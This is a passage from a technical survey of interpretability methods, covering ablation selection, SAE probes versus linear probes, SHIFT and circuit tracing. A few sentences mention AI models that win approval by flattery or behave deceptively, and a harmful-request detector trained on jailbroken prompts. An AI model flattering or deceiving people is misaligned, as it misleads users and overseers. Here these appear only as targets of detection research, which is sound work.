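Researchers often decide what to ablate by looking for latents whose activity correlates with the behaviour, but this can pick the wrong ones. Suppose two latents always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output, but removing the first does nothing. More ordinary text wouldn't help, because the two latents would have the same value there too. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observing a model on natural inputs doesn't determine how it responds to a change in a direction in which those inputs never vary.

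They recommend using gradients instead. A backward pass through the model gives the slope of the output y with respect to the activation, written ∇y. The predicted effect of removing latent i at one position is then

−fᵢ(x)(dᵢ · ∇y)

and the effects at different positions add up. One backward pass gives a prediction for every latent, which is far cheaper than ablating each in turn.

The comparison of the two approaches covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Latents were chosen on 7,063 prompts, and another 1,755 were kept for evaluation. When single latents were ablated, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for the correlation between the latent's activity and the output.

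The correlation used the latent's direction only at the last position of the prompt, but many of the latents were active only earlier. In those cases the prediction was often zero, which counted as wrong. This is a weakness of reading only the last position, but it differs from choosing the wrong sign, so the lower figures don't show that the predictions were worse than a coin toss.

In a further test, each method selected up to ten latents per task, which were then removed together on new prompts. The sets selected by gradient had a larger average effect than those selected by correlation, a rank test or probe weights, for every model and task. They also had a larger effect than those selected by a more elaborate activity-based method in three of the four models, but a smaller one in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison favours the gradient because it measures only the size of the effect, which is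 what the gradient estimates. A latent involved in almost everything the model does would also score well, even though removing it would be a poor way to change one behaviour.

In an example that Guo and colleagues chose after seeing the overall results, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the elaborate method ranked first barely changes this probability. Removing the latent it ranked 23rd raises the probability to 0.403, so that latent was suppressing the right answer. The gradient predicted both results closely.

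Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of ablation's effect, because they measure the effect of a small change and ablation makes a large one. If the output is the larger of two components' values, 5.1 and 5, extrapolating from the gradient gives a drop of 5.1 when the first component is removed, but the output actually falls by only 0.1. It therefore makes sense to use gradients to find candidates and then ablate them.

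### Repeating an ablation with another seed

If the latents in a dictionary change with the random seed, the results of ablating them may change too. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li trained five SAEs with different seeds in each of three settings, which differed in model, layer or SAE size. Li then matched latents one to one between SAEs by the similarity of their directions, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

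For each pair, Li removed one latent, separately removed its match and compared the two changes in the model's output. If δ is the change from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖²

with the top and bottom each added up over 500 images. Li counted an ablation as reproduced if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first.

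Li reproduced 12 per cent of ablations for a middle layer of DINOv2, 41 per cent for a late layer of SigLIP and 70 per cent for a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. None succeeded when the second SAE had fixed random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so a lenient test does not explain the successes. But only 50 of the 640 latents sampled in the worst setting, and 368 of 640 in the best, could be reproduced in all four other SAEs.

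In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with a similarity above 0.7 in both their encoder and decoder directions still failed. Two latents can add the same vector to the activation but be active on different parts of an image.

Li also tried replacing the match with a weighted mixture of all the latents in the second SAE, fitted to imitate the original latent. This raised the number of successes in the worst setting only from 304 to 345, and it almost never worked for latents without a close match. One might expect it to fix most of the failures if the two SAEs merely described the same space using different axes. The result counts against the idea that a different dictionary can always replace the original, at least for single latents in vision models. A whole set of latents for one concept might still transfer better than its individual members.

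Li predicted the outcome correctly for about 99 per cent of pairs by comparing what the two latents add at the SAE's layer, without running the later layers. Li added this check after seeing the main results, but it also worked on new images and on a second sample of latents.

### Searching for the most harmful combination

VPD's claim that unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination holds up fairly well when the removals are random. The VPD researchers also ran a harder test, using an optimiser to search for the most harmful combination on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. The optimiser could reduce each subcomponent only as far as its importance score allowed.

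| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model would produce become about 2.3 times less probable on average (a geometric average). After 20 steps of search, the text that the model generates still makes some sense. A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the model is much worse than guessing, because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

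Each of these subcomponents looks removable, and random combinations of them can usually be removed too, but removing some combinations destroys the output. The importance scores therefore describe the effects of typical removals and don't guarantee that only the remaining subcomponents matter.

The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a decomposition that withstood every such search would have to count nearly everything as important, and its descriptions would no longer be short. They accept that the supposedly inactive parts are somewhat involved, so a description that omits them is mostly but not completely faithful. They suggest judging robustness by the ablations that people would realistically perform and the inputs they care about. Their decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that a better search during training could make it much more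 robust.

This standard is sensible for someone who wants to remove a few known subcomponents, because they can test that removal on the inputs that matter to them. It is less useful for combining explanations of many single texts into an account of the whole model, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

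## Do labelled components make better classifiers than a probe?

Anyone who wants to remove or edit a component needs to know that the model uses it, but a classifier only needs components that are active when the concept is present and inactive when it isn't, whether or not the model uses them. Components are also easiest to compare with a linear probe in classification, because researchers can give both methods the same labelled texts and score them on the same new ones.

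### From one latent to all of them

The simplest classifier uses one latent and predicts that the concept is present whenever the latent's value is above a threshold t. In a JumpReLU SAE, this is already a linear classifier, because

fᵢ(x) > t exactly when wᵢ · x + bᵢ > t

for any t at or above the latent's own threshold. Here wᵢ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. A linear probe has the same form, but an optimiser uses labels to pick its direction, whereas the SAE's training picked the latent's direction without any. With plenty of correct labels, the probe should therefore do at least as well on texts like those in its training set. A single latent can be expected to win only if labels are scarce or wrong, or if the new texts are different.

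A sparse probe uses k latents, typically between 2 and 128, and fits a weight for each:

p = σ(v₁f₁(x) + … + v_k f_k(x) + b)

Researchers usually choose the latents by comparing each one's average value on the positive and negative examples and keeping the k latents with the largest differences. Because each latent is zero below its threshold, the sparse probe's sum is not a linear function of x, so it can draw some boundaries that a linear probe can't.

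A dense probe on latents skips the selection and fits a weight for every latent in the dictionary. Inserting the SAE's equation for x into an ordinary linear probe shows how the two are related:

w · x = w · b_dec + (the sum, over every latent i, of fᵢ(x)(w · dᵢ)) + w · ε

An ordinary probe is therefore a dense probe on latents, with weights w · dᵢ, plus a term from the reconstruction error ε. A classifier built only on latents lacks that error term.

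### Why components might help

A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations has about 3,500 weights to fit, one for each number in the activation at a position, and ten labelled texts leave most of them undetermined. A sparse probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights and a bias to fit. If the SAE has a latent for the concept, a few examples might be enough to find it.

However, choosing the latents also uses up data. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, each active on a random half of all texts, and a researcher has five positive and five negative examples. About 32 latents would separate the ten texts perfectly by chance. Most real latents are active far less often, so this would happen less often. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents, some will always correlate with a concept by chance. They use this to explain why SAEs with frozen random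 parts still did well at sparse probing.

Components might also transfer better to new kinds of text. A probe that can use every dimension may pick up accidental properties of its training texts, such as their punctuation, while a latent for the concept should be less affected. If a classifier built from components does use an accidental property, a reviewer could spot it by reading the components' labels.

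### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested these hopes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks range from fairly simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows from another. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token in layer 20, the layer where ordinary probes did best. Each sparse probe used 16 or 128 latents from an SAE with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

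They compared these probes with five methods that work directly on the activations: logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each method, they chose from ten settings. They measured performance by AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

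With so many SAEs and settings, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some datasets by luck. Someone building a classifier can't take advantage of this, because they have to choose a method before seeing the test results. The researchers therefore picked the best of the five baselines on separate validation data and recorded its test AUC. They then repeated this with the SAE probes added to the candidates. The difference in test AUC measures how much it helps to have SAE probes available.

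With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because they thought components would help mainly when a good probe is hard to train. They then tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
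| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped, test labels left correct | No average gain at any noise level |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, for eight datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data are a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe chosen in advance.

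One of the shifted tasks shows how a latent can fail to transfer. The classifier was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on French ones. The best latent, labelled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. It responded reliably to the English phrase but not to the concept its label describes.

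The labels also didn't always describe what the classifiers relied on. For deciding whether a historical figure was male, the best latent was labelled "references to female individuals", which makes sense. For a task about Italy, the best latent had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". For headlines from the Obama years, the best latent was one for strings of numbers, with an AUC of 0.782. A reviewer reading only the labels would have objected to the last two latents, rightly for the headlines, because the clue looks accidental, but wrongly for Italy, because the latent was fine and only its label was mistaken.

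### Why the early results looked better

The same project had initially found a positive result on about 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27 per cent of the combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35 per cent of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They seemed to do especially well when many labels were wrong. The researchers recommended them as a useful additional tool, but withdrew the recommendation when they expanded the study.

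A win rate of 27 per cent helps only someone who can tell in advance which cases will be wins. In the later procedure, the researchers tested whether this was possible and found no gain. They also describe how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until someone built a stronger baseline.

The clearest example concerns information spread over a whole text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on one dataset. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value at the last token. For a fair comparison, they gave the ordinary probes the highest value of each activation dimension. But a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling works badly for ordinary probes.

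When they pooled the latents themselves, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat last-token baselines rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then trained an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text. It learns a vector v that scores each position, as a linear probe does, and a second vector q that determines how much each position counts:

score = a₁(v · x₁) + a₂(v · x₂) + … + a_T(v · x_T)

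The weights a sum to 1 and are larger at positions where q · x is larger. When the baselines included this probe and every method could use either the last token or the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 per cent.

Something similar happened when the researchers used latents to find faults in datasets. In a collection of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, a latent active mainly on full stops and other punctuation told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts ended in a full stop more often. Readable components weren't needed to discover this. When the researchers ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it too was most active on punctuation.

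The SAE was still more convenient because its latents already had labels. It may also have an advantage when a classifier uses several unrelated clues. A linear probe combines these clues into one direction, and the examples that score highest on it may reveal only the main clue.

The most favourable result for labelled components came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent that was active on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the official labels, and often seemed to be right. Three language models voting on 1,000 sentences disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe, which had learned from the faulty labels. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate, so the latent must have done worse where the official labels were right. The latent is therefore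 useful for checking the labels, but not as a replacement for the probe. The probe's disagreements with the labels also identified many sentences that really were ungrammatical.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

A broad benchmark can hide an advantage on the tasks that matter most for safety. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one such task, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They expected a probe on a few latents to transfer better than a linear probe because it would be less able to learn accidental correlations.

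They trained on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful ones from the HarmBench collection and harmless ones from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, passages meant to trick a model into complying, to some harmful prompts. They also placed some harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as counting its words, and labelled the result harmless. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training, such as giving synonyms for the key words in a harmful request.

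On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Sparse probes with around 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

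To see what the SAEs were losing, the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Some of the information that helps a probe transfer therefore seems to be in the reconstruction error, which no latent captures.

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations but can't tell which is right. The dictionary may lack directions that matter for harmful intent, or its latents may mix them with other things. The latents may also capture accidental clues as well as they capture real ones, so using fewer latents wouldn't favour the real ones. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, so that even a perfect SAE would need many latents to express it.

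Two features of the experiment make it hard to draw a general conclusion. First, the linear probe scored almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts, so an SAE probe could do worse but had practically no room to do better. Second, the SAE indirectly helped the linear probe. In an early version of the data, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best classifiers, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the same clues and transferred less well.

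### Was the comparison fair?

Both studies used a single layer, but a model might represent one concept most cleanly at layer 10 and another at layer 30. If a concept is no longer represented cleanly by layer 20, a linear probe there can still combine many weak signals spread across the activation, while a sparse probe can use only its few latents. Using the layer where ordinary probes do best therefore probably favours them somewhat. A fairer comparison would choose the layer for each method separately, using validation data.

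The SAEs may also not have been good enough. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. They acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a classifier only a little.

Artificial data can show whether an SAE classifies poorly because of the SAE itself or because the concept is badly defined. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from known features, so each concept to be detected is a real direction by construction. Linear probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on this data, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. (F1 combines precision with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1.) Vague concepts can't explain this gap, so it must come from the SAEs. But the comparison covered only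 the 4,096 most common features, and the probes were trained on a sample of two million activations with perfect labels. The result doesn't show how SAEs and probes compare when labels are scarce.

The gap also appears outside language models. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted a physics model's errors in estimating angles with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation tests for that task.

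*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests linear probes and SAEs on combinations of concepts withheld from training, and argues that both fail. Under superposition, a straight boundary that separates the combinations seen in training may fail on new ones. The paper favours sparse coding, which runs a separate optimisation on every input to find the active latents, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates them in one step. This is a reason to think that a good decomposition could beat a linear probe, but it is not evidence that today's SAEs do. The extra computation would also make a classifier based on sparse coding slower.

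### Results in favour of components

Some published comparisons favour SAE classifiers. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Gallifant and colleagues built classifiers from all the latents, pooling them over the text and reducing each to on or off. These classifiers beat ordinary probes on datasets relevant to safety, but the probes used only one token. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried reducing latents to on or off and found that it didn't help much.

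Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examined this disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They agree that stronger baselines shrink the apparent advantage, but they don't think pooling alone explains the difference, because both groups looked at pooling. The two experiments also differed in data, choice of latents and type of classifier, and nobody has varied these one at a time. For a concept known in advance, they advise starting with a well-tuned supervised probe and giving every method the same number of labels.

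The case for components is stronger when a researcher has no examples of the behaviour to be detected. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that one anomaly detector, trained without any unsafe examples, had an average AUROC of 0.692 on raw activations and 0.806 on SAE latents. An ordinary probe can't be trained without such examples, so this result doesn't conflict with the negative ones. The same paper cites Kantamneni and colleagues as finding exceptions in favour of SAEs when data are scarce, imbalanced, noisy or shifted, but their final paper reports no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

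At least one company has put an SAE classifier into use. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in October 2025, describes probes that detect personal information in text handled by AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The companies trained the probes on synthetic data, and Goodfire reports that SAE probes transferred to real data much better than other probes. Smith and colleagues had looked for this advantage and not found it. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and nobody outside the two companies appears to have repeated the comparison.

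Goodfire also says that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than asking a language model to judge each text, with comparable performance. That is a good argument for probes, but not for SAE probes in particular, since an ordinary linear probe costs no more. Goodfire's staff seem to have had mixed results. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a set of notes on a podcast interview with two of them, lists personal information among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than classifiers on raw activations. The notes give no figures, so we can't tell from them which result is typical.

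### Removing what a classifier should not use

In all these comparisons, researchers judge a classifier by how well it predicts labels. That can't work for the biographies of male professors and female nurses, where the labels fit gender as well as profession. Marks and colleagues designed a method for this situation called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from an ordinary classifier and uses components to change what it relies on:

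1. Find the latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. The researchers estimate from gradients what setting each latent to zero would do, with ten gradient steps between the latent's value and zero to make the estimate more accurate.
2. Have a person read the strongest examples for each latent, along with the output tokens it promotes, and mark the latents that are irrelevant to the task.
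3. Set the marked latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If wanted, retrain the classifier's final linear layer on the same biased data, with the marked latents still at zero.

For Gemma-2-2B, the person marked 43 of 46 latents as irrelevant, an even larger share than the 55 of 67 for Pythia-70M.

The researchers then tested the result on balanced data. The table gives accuracies as percentages. A good classifier has high accuracy for profession and accuracy near 50 per cent for gender, which means its answers no longer depend on gender. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy for profession in any one group, such as male nurses.

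| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
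| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. On Gemma, removing the latents also made the classifier worse at recognising professions, and retraining repaired this. Retraining on biased data didn't restore the bias, probably because gender was no longer easy to read from the activations, so the new layer had to rely on profession.

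The choice of latents mattered, since removing the same number of random ones did nothing. The person chose latents about as well as an automatic method that used balanced data, which a real user of SHIFT would not have. The same automatic method worked much worse with neurons, because the neurons that carried gender also helped to predict profession.

The strongest competitor was the concept bottleneck, a classifier that uses only how closely each text matches a set of concept vectors. Like SHIFT, it needs no balanced data. On Gemma, it clearly beat SHIFT without retraining and came within five percentage points of SHIFT with retraining.

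### Deleting the words works too

Other researchers later repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and argued that the task was too easy. Of the 55 latents removed, ten came from an SAE placed directly after the embedding. At that point the model hasn't combined information from different positions, so a latent can respond only to particular tokens, such as "she" or "Mrs". Removing only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent.

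They then deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the remaining text, without using an SAE. At layer 1, the probe's profession accuracy was 93.7 per cent and its worst-group accuracy was 89.2 per cent, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, its profession accuracy was 86.5 per cent.

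Deleting gendered words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT is meant to work without that knowledge. The biographies hardly test this difference, because a simple list of the words more common in one class than in the other would probably have "she" and "he" near the top. The critics conclude that success on this task can't show whether SAEs find anything beyond individual words, not that SHIFT is a bad method.

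### Harder tests of SHIFT

Later versions of the test use other pairs of concepts, such as whether a product review is positive and what kind of product it is about. Some results looked promising. But the standard automated version, spurious correlation removal, is one of the two measures that Chanin advises against using to judge SAEs, so good scores on it are weak support for SHIFT.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried similar trimming on three of the tasks where SAE probes had transferred badly. They started with eight latents per task, had a language model rank them by how relevant their labels were, and dropped the least relevant ones. In two tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. In the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the drop the shift had caused. Most of that drop came from relevant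 latents that stopped working on the new texts, like the one for "living room", and removing irrelevant latents can't fix that.

Marks and colleagues had a more serious use in mind for SHIFT. When people train a model by rewarding answers they approve of, their data may not distinguish good behaviour from behaviour that merely wins approval, just as the biographies don't distinguish profession from gender. Someone using SHIFT could look for latents that track approval and remove them. The critics suggested testing whether SHIFT can separate correctness from flattery in reward models, the classifiers that score answers during such training. In 2025, they knew of no study that had done so. They also proposed using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already tried using SAE probes without SHIFT to detect deceptive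 behaviour, and found that linear probes did better.

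## What do the connections between components add?

The connections between components show which earlier components raise or lower a later one, and by how much. A classifier does not use this information, because it takes only the components' values as input. Researchers can calculate a connection from the weights alone, which gives a number that holds for every input, although the connection may never affect the model's computation on real text. They can also run the model on one input and measure how strongly one component influenced another, but that influence may be absent on the next input.

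### Reading a connection from the weights

Suppose latent i belongs to a transcoder at one layer and latent j to a transcoder at a later layer. When latent i has the value fᵢ, it adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its decoder vector. The later transcoder then takes the dot product of the stream with wⱼ, the encoder vector of latent j. Because the stream is a running total, latent i's direct share of that dot product is

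wⱼ · (fᵢdᵢ) = fᵢ(wⱼ · dᵢ)

The factor wⱼ · dᵢ, the dot product of latent j's encoder vector and latent i's decoder vector, is the strength of the connection, also called a virtual weight. It contains no activations, so it is the same for every model input (again ignoring the model's rescaling step). If it is 0.8 and latent i has the value 5, latent j's input rises by 4, which may or may not take it past its threshold.

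This covers two latents at the same position in the text. Between positions, an attention head has to carry the information across, and latent i's share becomes

A × fᵢ(wⱼ · W_OV dᵢ)

W_OV is the product of the two matrices that determine what the head moves, and it is the same for every input. A is the share of the head's attention that goes from the later position to the earlier one, and it changes with the input.

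A head computes A with two further matrices. W_Q turns the activation at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the activation at each earlier position into a key. The better a query matches a key, the higher the attention score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Since VPD splits both matrices into rank-one subcomponents, Braun and colleagues can write the score as a sum over pairs, one from each matrix:

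score = the sum, over every query subcomponent c and key subcomponent k, of (v_c · x)(u_c · R u_k)(v_k · x′)

Here x is the activation at the current position, x′ is the activation at the earlier one, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between them. The outer factors measure how active the two subcomponents are. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, and each head has its own value for it. (The sum leaves out the remainders Δ.)

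To compare pairs, the researchers scale the middle factor by the lengths of the two v vectors and adjust its sign based on the usual sign of each subcomponent's activation. The usual signs come from data, so the measure depends partly on the model's inputs. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which form 720 pairs, few enough to plot.

### Attention to the previous token

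One head in that layer puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Such previous-token heads are common in language models, and researchers usually treat the head as the unit that performs the behaviour. But other heads in the same layer also attend to the previous token a good deal.

Braun and colleagues started with the largest query subcomponent, number 316, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, which are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively. Their connection is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, as attention to recent tokens requires. The same pattern appears in several heads, so judging by the weights, this one pair seemed to produce attention to recent tokens across the layer.

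The researchers then tested this by ablation. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no distinguishable difference.

This test alone doesn't show that the pair is responsible, because subcomponent 316 also interacts with other key subcomponents. With 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets and newlines, it directs attention further back, to the last boundary in the text. So the researchers ran another test, removing only the term for 316 and 329 from the attention scores. Attention to the recent past disappeared across the heads. This is good evidence that the pair is responsible, but it comes from a single query subcomponent, the one anyone would have expected to matter most.

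The heads seem to take their input from mostly different parts of the residual stream, which would let the layer move more information than one head could. The measured differences from random matrices were small, and the researchers call this evidence weak.

### Large weights between components that never meet

The previous-token pair was a favourable case because both subcomponents are active on nearly every token. Most components are rarely active, and two of them can be strongly connected without ever being active together.

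Superposition makes such connections unavoidable because the components' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Almost every pair has some connection, whether or not it serves a function in the model. In 256 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product with an absolute value of about 0.06. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given direction would usually have a dot product with it above 0.2.

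*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a research note from Anthropic, measures the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and output logits. In one example, the model has to predict the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model usually outweigh this connection, so it does little harm, but someone who sorted the weights by size would see it first.

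The size of a connection's weight is an unreliable guide to its usefulness. For a latent that is active on Chinese text, the largest weights do promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters, but across the model, helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. The researchers therefore estimated how much each connection changes the output probabilities on about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. The remaining 15 per cent is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

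Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, had found the same problem at a much larger scale. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connected pairs of latents were never active together in millions of tokens. Giving less weight to pairs that are rarely active together filters out some of these connections. But the list of connections then depends on a sample of text, and the main reason for reading weights was that they hold for every input.

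### Tracing influence on one input

Measuring each component's influence as the model processes a particular input avoids this problem, because inactive components cannot have any influence. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al.), which introduced SHIFT, does this with SAEs placed throughout Pythia-70M. Its diagram has a node for each latent at each position and for each reconstruction error.

For subject–verb agreement, the inputs are pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". To estimate the effect of patching in one node's value from the other sentence, the researchers use the same kind of gradient estimate as for ablations, multiplying the slope of m by the change in the node. For a connection from an earlier node to a later one, the estimate has one more factor:

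effect of a connection ≈ (slope of m with respect to the later node) × (slope of the later node with respect to the earlier one) × (change in the earlier node)

The researchers average the effects over many examples and keep the nodes and connections above chosen thresholds, which leaves a sparse feature circuit. Estimates from a single gradient were accurate except in the earliest parts of the model, where they were too low, so the researchers used ten gradient steps, as in SHIFT.

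One circuit covers sentences that begin like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". Along one route, early latents detect the number of the subject and promote matching verbs. Along another, latents that detect the start and end of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. The researchers kept only 86 nodes so that the diagram would be readable. When they replaced everything outside those nodes with average values, the model kept 21 per cent of its performance on the task, so much of the behaviour depends on parts of the model that the diagram leaves out.

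Transcoders can make the slopes exact because they replace the nonlinear step inside each MLP layer. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used transcoders to calculate effects through MLP layers and W_OV without approximation.

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs on the same principle, with a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Run by itself, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they therefore add the missing error back and copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the original run. Everything between two latents is then linear, and the connection from s to t is

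(value of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t, given the copied attention patterns)

The values of the connections into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. By default, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and from there to latents that promote "DAG". The transcoder might reproduce the model's output through a different mechanism, so the researchers also changed latents in the original model and found that later latents mostly responded as the graph predicted.

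### Six parts or 150?

Braun and colleagues made similar graphs from VPD's subcomponents. They multiply the earlier subcomponent's activation, its causal importance, and the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation with respect to the earlier one's. They block gradients through all other subcomponents so that only direct influence counts.

The gendered pronoun in "the princess lost her crown" shows how much a graph depends on the way researchers prune it. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers first looked for a small set of subcomponents that predicts "her" when all others are absent. They found six, which form the two routes described earlier, one for femaleness and one for the verb "lost". They then looked for a set that still predicts "her" when an adversary fully or partly restores other subcomponents, and needed 150.

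| Other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with 6 | Probability of "her" with 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Present in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Present in amounts chosen by an adversary | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents give an incomplete explanation, although they also work for "the lady lost her crown". They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because the search left out subcomponents that raise the probability of other words. They also fail completely against the adversary, because nothing in the set suppresses those words. The set of 150 does better but is still incomplete, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

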